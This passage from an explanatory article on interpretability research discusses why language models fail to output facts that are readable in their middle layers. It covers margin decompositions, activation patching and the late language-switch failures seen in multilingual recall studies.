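Random labels also don't rule out every shortcut. The trained probe could learn that some cities are the right answer more often than others, but the control could not, because its labels were random. Pham and colleagues' pairs of models would allow a sharper test. A probe trained on some of their invented people should find the contradicting universities of the other people in the conflicted model, but not in its clean twin, which was not trained on the contradictions. If the probe did equally well on both models, the answers would be coming from the probe.

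A network may not use a right answer even if it is present inside the network. To test this, Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction that the logit lens reads as the right token, at the layer where the token was most readable. This lowered the token's final margin by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while removing an equal amount in a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. Some drop is expected, because anything removed from the residual stream stays missing unless later layers restore it. Ruscio and Thompson also warn that a flaw in how they matched records could affect this test in the eight main models.

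### Why a readable answer loses

A right answer can be readable in the middle layers and still have a lower logit than its rival at the end. Ruscio and Thompson split this final margin into two parts. They average the final vectors for all 500 questions, and treat each question's vector as that average plus a remainder. Each logit, and therefore the margin, splits in the same way:

margin = (answer's baseline − rival's baseline) + (answer's specific support − rival's specific support)

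The baseline comes from the average vector, so it shows which words the model leans towards regardless of the question. The specific support comes from the remainder.

Suppose a composer was born in Linz, but the model says Vienna. In this invented example, Linz has a baseline of 3.0 and specific support of 8.0, for a logit of 11.0. Vienna has a baseline of 5.0 and specific support of 7.5, for a logit of 12.5. Linz gets 0.5 more specific support from the question, but Vienna's baseline is 2.0 higher, so Linz's margin is −1.5.

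In the eight models, the wrong token had a higher baseline than the correct one in 67% to 82% of failures. Common words also tended to have higher baselines, with a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.57 between a token's baseline and the logarithm of its frequency. Part of the bias towards wrong tokens arises because the researchers compared the correct token with its strongest competitor in each failure, and a high baseline can make a token the strongest competitor.

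If common words win because of this head start, removing it should restore many right answers. The researchers removed the direction in the final vector that tracks word frequency. In other runs, they set the support for the right token, the rival or both to the median level in questions the model had answered correctly. The table shows how often the right first token then ranked highest. The last column covers five further models from the Qwen3 family.

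| Change to the final vector | Eight models, 1B to 8B | Five Qwen3 models, 0.6B to 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the frequency direction | 1.7% to 5.4% | 0.7% to 1.1% |
| Random change of the same size as that removal | 0.5% to 2.1% | 1.5% to 2.7% |
| Adjust the rival's support | 2.6% to 7.6% | 1.2% to 5.9% |
| Raise the right token's support | 83.0% to 92.2% | 47.0% to 85.4% |
| Adjust both | 85.6% to 96.7% | 67.3% to 91.5% |

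Raising the right token's support has a high success rate, but the experimenter has to know the right answer to make this change, and the change adds directly to that answer's logit. Raising the support for Graz to the same level would presumably make the model say "Graz" about as often. The success of the change also follows from arithmetic. The researchers could calculate beforehand whether the original rival would still be ahead, and in every case where they predicted it would be, the right token failed to win.

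So the 83% to 92% result shows that right tokens usually lose by less than this boost adds, but not that the models had stored those answers. Ruscio and Thompson make a similar point, concluding only that a token wins if it gets enough support. When the researchers matched readable and unreadable failures with similar margins, the boost worked less often for the readable ones in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points. It should have worked more often for them if readable answers had been on the verge of winning.

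After a correct first token, the model also has to produce most of the answer, such as the right surname for a person called William. With the boost applied, the eight models gave a fully correct answer in only 30.5% to 38.0% of failures. Some of these successes may come from the hint, since a model that has just written "New" can often guess the rest.

These results come from a single preprint. The code for its first version mistakenly applied the final normalisation step twice, which distorted every measurement at the end of the network. After correcting this, the prompts and other parts of the method, the researchers withdrew their claim that models fall into two types according to whether raising the right answer's support is enough to make the model give it. In one model, raising that support had almost never worked in the first version, but it worked in 90.7% of failures after the corrections.

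### What word frequency leaves unexplained

Removing the frequency direction left the wrong token ahead of the right one in about 95% or more of failures, and in the Qwen3 models it did no better than a random change. A general preference for common words therefore can't fully explain why the models don't give the right answers. The comparison with the boost is less informative, because the boost targets one known answer while the removal affects every word.

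The edit targets only answer frequency, which is how often a word appears in general text. Overshadowing by a common association would depend mainly on pairing frequency, so it would appear in the specific part of the margin, which the edit leaves mostly intact. One direction may also not capture everything a model has learned about word frequency.

Better evidence comes from questions that a model answered correctly in one format and incorrectly in another. The researchers changed only details such as whether the prompt used "Question:" or "Q:", or included an instruction to answer briefly. The fact and the correct answer stayed the same, as did every count of how often they appear in the training texts. Frequency may have made the margin between the right and wrong answers small enough for formatting to matter, but it can't explain why one format succeeded and the other failed.

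Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 such questions per model and copied internal states from the successful prompt into the failing one. Copying the vector at the final position, three-quarters of the way through the network, recovered the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying the vector from a different question recovered it in at most 12%, so the vector contained information specific to the fact. By that depth, it may already have contained a nearly finished answer, as in the experiments that copied states between dated and undated questions.

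Replacing only the outputs of the late MLPs recovered 50% to 90%, compared with at most 10% when the replacement outputs came from a different question. Replacing only the late attention outputs recovered 24% to 64%, and the difference from the same control was statistically significant in only two of the eight models. This is another reason to include MLPs in any account of late competition between answers. But replacing a band of middle layers often worked as well, so the results don't identify one place where the right answer gains support.

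These recoveries apply to few questions. The search tested 500 questions in four formats on each model, and it found at most 45 per model where changing the format recovered the correct answer. For most of the questions that a model got wrong, no format produced the correct answer. The models may never have stored many of those correct answers.

### A right answer in the wrong language

Models often answer the same question differently in different languages. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, asked Llama 2 7B for the capital of Canada in Chinese. The logit lens showed the English word "Ottawa" in the middle layers, but the model replied with the Chinese word for Toronto.

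When the same model answered correctly in other languages, the right answer typically rose in both English and the language of the question from about layer 12 of 32. Around layer 28, the English word fell back and the word in the question's language took over. The researchers interpret this as a shared stage of recall followed by a late switch into the language of the reply.

The shared stage does not have to be in English. In the middle layers of BLOOM, the top-scoring tokens came from several European languages. English made up only 31.3% of BLOOM's training text, compared with 89.7% of Llama 2's, and BLOOM is also a much smaller model, with 560 million parameters. The logit lens can display only words, so "Ottawa" in the middle layers may be the closest word to a representation that isn't specific to any language.

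Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, measured how often each stage fails. They tested Llama 3.2 3B on 477 facts in each of six languages, with prompts such as "The main religion in Thailand is". In the five languages other than English (Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish), the model was right only 21.3% of the time. They divided its errors into two groups:

- in 21.7% of errors, the right English answer reached the top in the middle layers, but the model failed to convert it
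- in the other 78.3%, the right English answer never reached the top

To test whether the model could have converted the answers in the first group, the researchers asked it to translate the English words. It succeeded 56.1% of the time. They calculated the average difference between its internal states on translation prompts and on factual prompts, and added that difference at layer 21 while it answered factual questions. Among questions where the right English answer had formed, the share the model converted correctly rose from about 40% to 68%.

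Like Hossain and colleagues' averaged date vector, this one can't contain a particular answer, so the words must have come from the model. This is good evidence that many of these errors were failed conversions rather than gaps in the model's vocabulary or knowledge.

The second group is harder to interpret. If the English answer never becomes the top token, it may be missing from the weights, or it may only be hard to retrieve with a prompt in another language. One sign of a retrieval problem is that the kind of fact requested, such as "religion", was the top token at layer 16 for 43% of English prompts but only 33% of prompts in other languages. Lu and colleagues therefore made a second vector from prompts that included five worked examples, and added it at layer 3. The correct English answer then formed more often. Together, the two vectors raised final accuracy by 19 percentage points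 on average, and by 37.6 points in the language where the model had done worst.

Putting the five worked examples in the prompt helped more than the vectors did. Either way, the model had stored some of the answers in the second group, and the original prompt had failed to bring them out. The experiments don't show how many of the other answers the model had never learned.

Wang and colleagues identify the late switch of language as the main point of failure, but Lu and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of errors to it. The results probably differ because the two studies counted different errors. Wang and colleagues looked at facts that the model got right in English, which excludes most facts it had never learned, while Lu and colleagues counted every error in the other five languages.

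The two studies also scored answers differently. Lu and colleagues looked for the answer in the next token. Wang and colleagues read the whole answer, because a wrong answer can start with the right token. For example, the Chinese names for Antarctica and South America start with the same character, and BLOOM gave South America as the location of Antarctica's Vinson Massif. Both studies used small models, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to current commercial systems.

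### Two stored facts or one failed conversion

A model can answer Ottawa in English and Toronto in Chinese without having stored two incompatible facts. In the Chinese run of Wang and colleagues' example, Ottawa is the leading answer in the middle layers, and Toronto appears only during the switch to Chinese. This suggests that the model recalled Ottawa but failed to express it in Chinese.

The pattern would be different if the model had stored two conflicting answers. Russian texts often credit Alexander Popov with inventing the radio, while English ones usually credit Guglielmo Marconi. A model trained on both might retrieve Popov when asked in Russian and Marconi when asked in English. Popov should be the top-ranked answer in the middle layers when the question is in Russian, in whatever spelling the logit lens shows, and should remain the answer when the question is reworded in Russian.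 Adding a cue such as "according to Russian textbooks" to the English question should also make the model answer Popov.

The model might instead have one stored answer that it can retrieve only when asked in English. If asked in Chinese, it would have to guess, and Toronto is a natural guess for a question about a Canadian city. The middle layers might show Toronto, as they would if the model had learned a false fact. But a guess is more likely than a learned false fact to change when the question is reworded, and if the model is guessing, other Canadian cities should have logits not far below Toronto's.

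An experimenter could partly separate these cases without looking inside the model by asking the question in Chinese and requesting a reply in English. If the model then says Ottawa, it probably recalled the right answer before but failed to convert it into Chinese. If it still says Toronto, the error arose earlier, because the model recalled either a different fact or none. Requesting English might itself help the model recall Ottawa, so this test would work best alongside a reading of the middle layers.

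Neither study can show that models hold different facts in different languages, because both used questions with the same right answer in every language. A researcher could settle whether this is possible by training a model on invented biographies, with English texts that place Niels Cavalli at one university and Chinese texts that place him at another, then asking about him in each language. If the middle layers encoded the university that matched the language of the question, and the model could also name both universities in English when given the right cue, the weights would have to store the two answers as separate facts.
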